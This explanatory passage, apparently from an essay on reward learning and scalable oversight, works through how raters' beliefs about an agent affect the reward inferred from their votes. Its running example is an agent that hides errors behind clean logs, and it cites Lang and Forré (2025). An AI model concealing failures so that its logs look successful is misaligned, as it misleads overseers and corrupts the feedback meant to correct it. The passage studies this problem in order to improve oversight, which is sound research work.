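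A developer who knows that she believes success is 90 percent likely can avoid this mistake, but still can't tell how she feels about hidden failures. With visible failures fixed at 0, all of these reward functions fit her votes:

| Success | Hidden failure | Clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −9 | 1.8 |

The votes cannot determine whether a hidden failure is the best or the worst thing the agent could do. More votes from the same rater would not help, because they would only make the measurement of the 1.8 more precise. In general, if the developer changes $G$ in any way that shifts $\hat G$ equally for everything the rater might see, her votes will stay the same. Her beliefs determine which changes do this.

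Raters with the same values but different beliefs can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a second group knows that this agent often hides errors, and thinks a clean log means success only half the time. A clean log is worth 1.0 to them, so they prefer it to visible errors 73 percent of the time. The developer then has two equations,

$$0.9\,g_1 + 0.1\,g_2 = 1.8, \qquad 0.5\,g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 = 1.0,$$

and the only solution is a reward of $g_1 = 2$ for success and $g_2 = 0$ for a hidden failure.

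This works only if the developer is right about the groups' beliefs, and a small mistake about them leads to a small error only if those beliefs are far enough apart. If the second group believed success was 50 percent likely and he thinks they believed it was 55 percent likely, he will infer a reward of about −0.26 for a hidden failure, which is a modest error. But if the second group had believed success was 80 percent likely, close to the first group's 90, and he made the same five-point mistake by putting the figure at 85, he would infer −1.8. That error is almost as large as the difference in reward between success and failure.

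A rater's beliefs can also vary with the situation. Lang and colleagues note that a rater may suspect a hidden error more readily when the log is empty than when it shows that an earlier step succeeded. A developer who asks her once how often the agent hides errors, and applies her answer everywhere, would miss this difference.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the idea of modelling raters' beliefs to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. For simpler work, a developer may not need a model of beliefs. He could show a random sample of raters the full record, including the discarded error messages, and ask them to compare a hidden failure with a visible one. If they were evenly split, he would know that they valued a hidden failure no more than a visible one. If even the full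 record is too long or too technical for the raters to understand, this method fails and he has to estimate what they believe.
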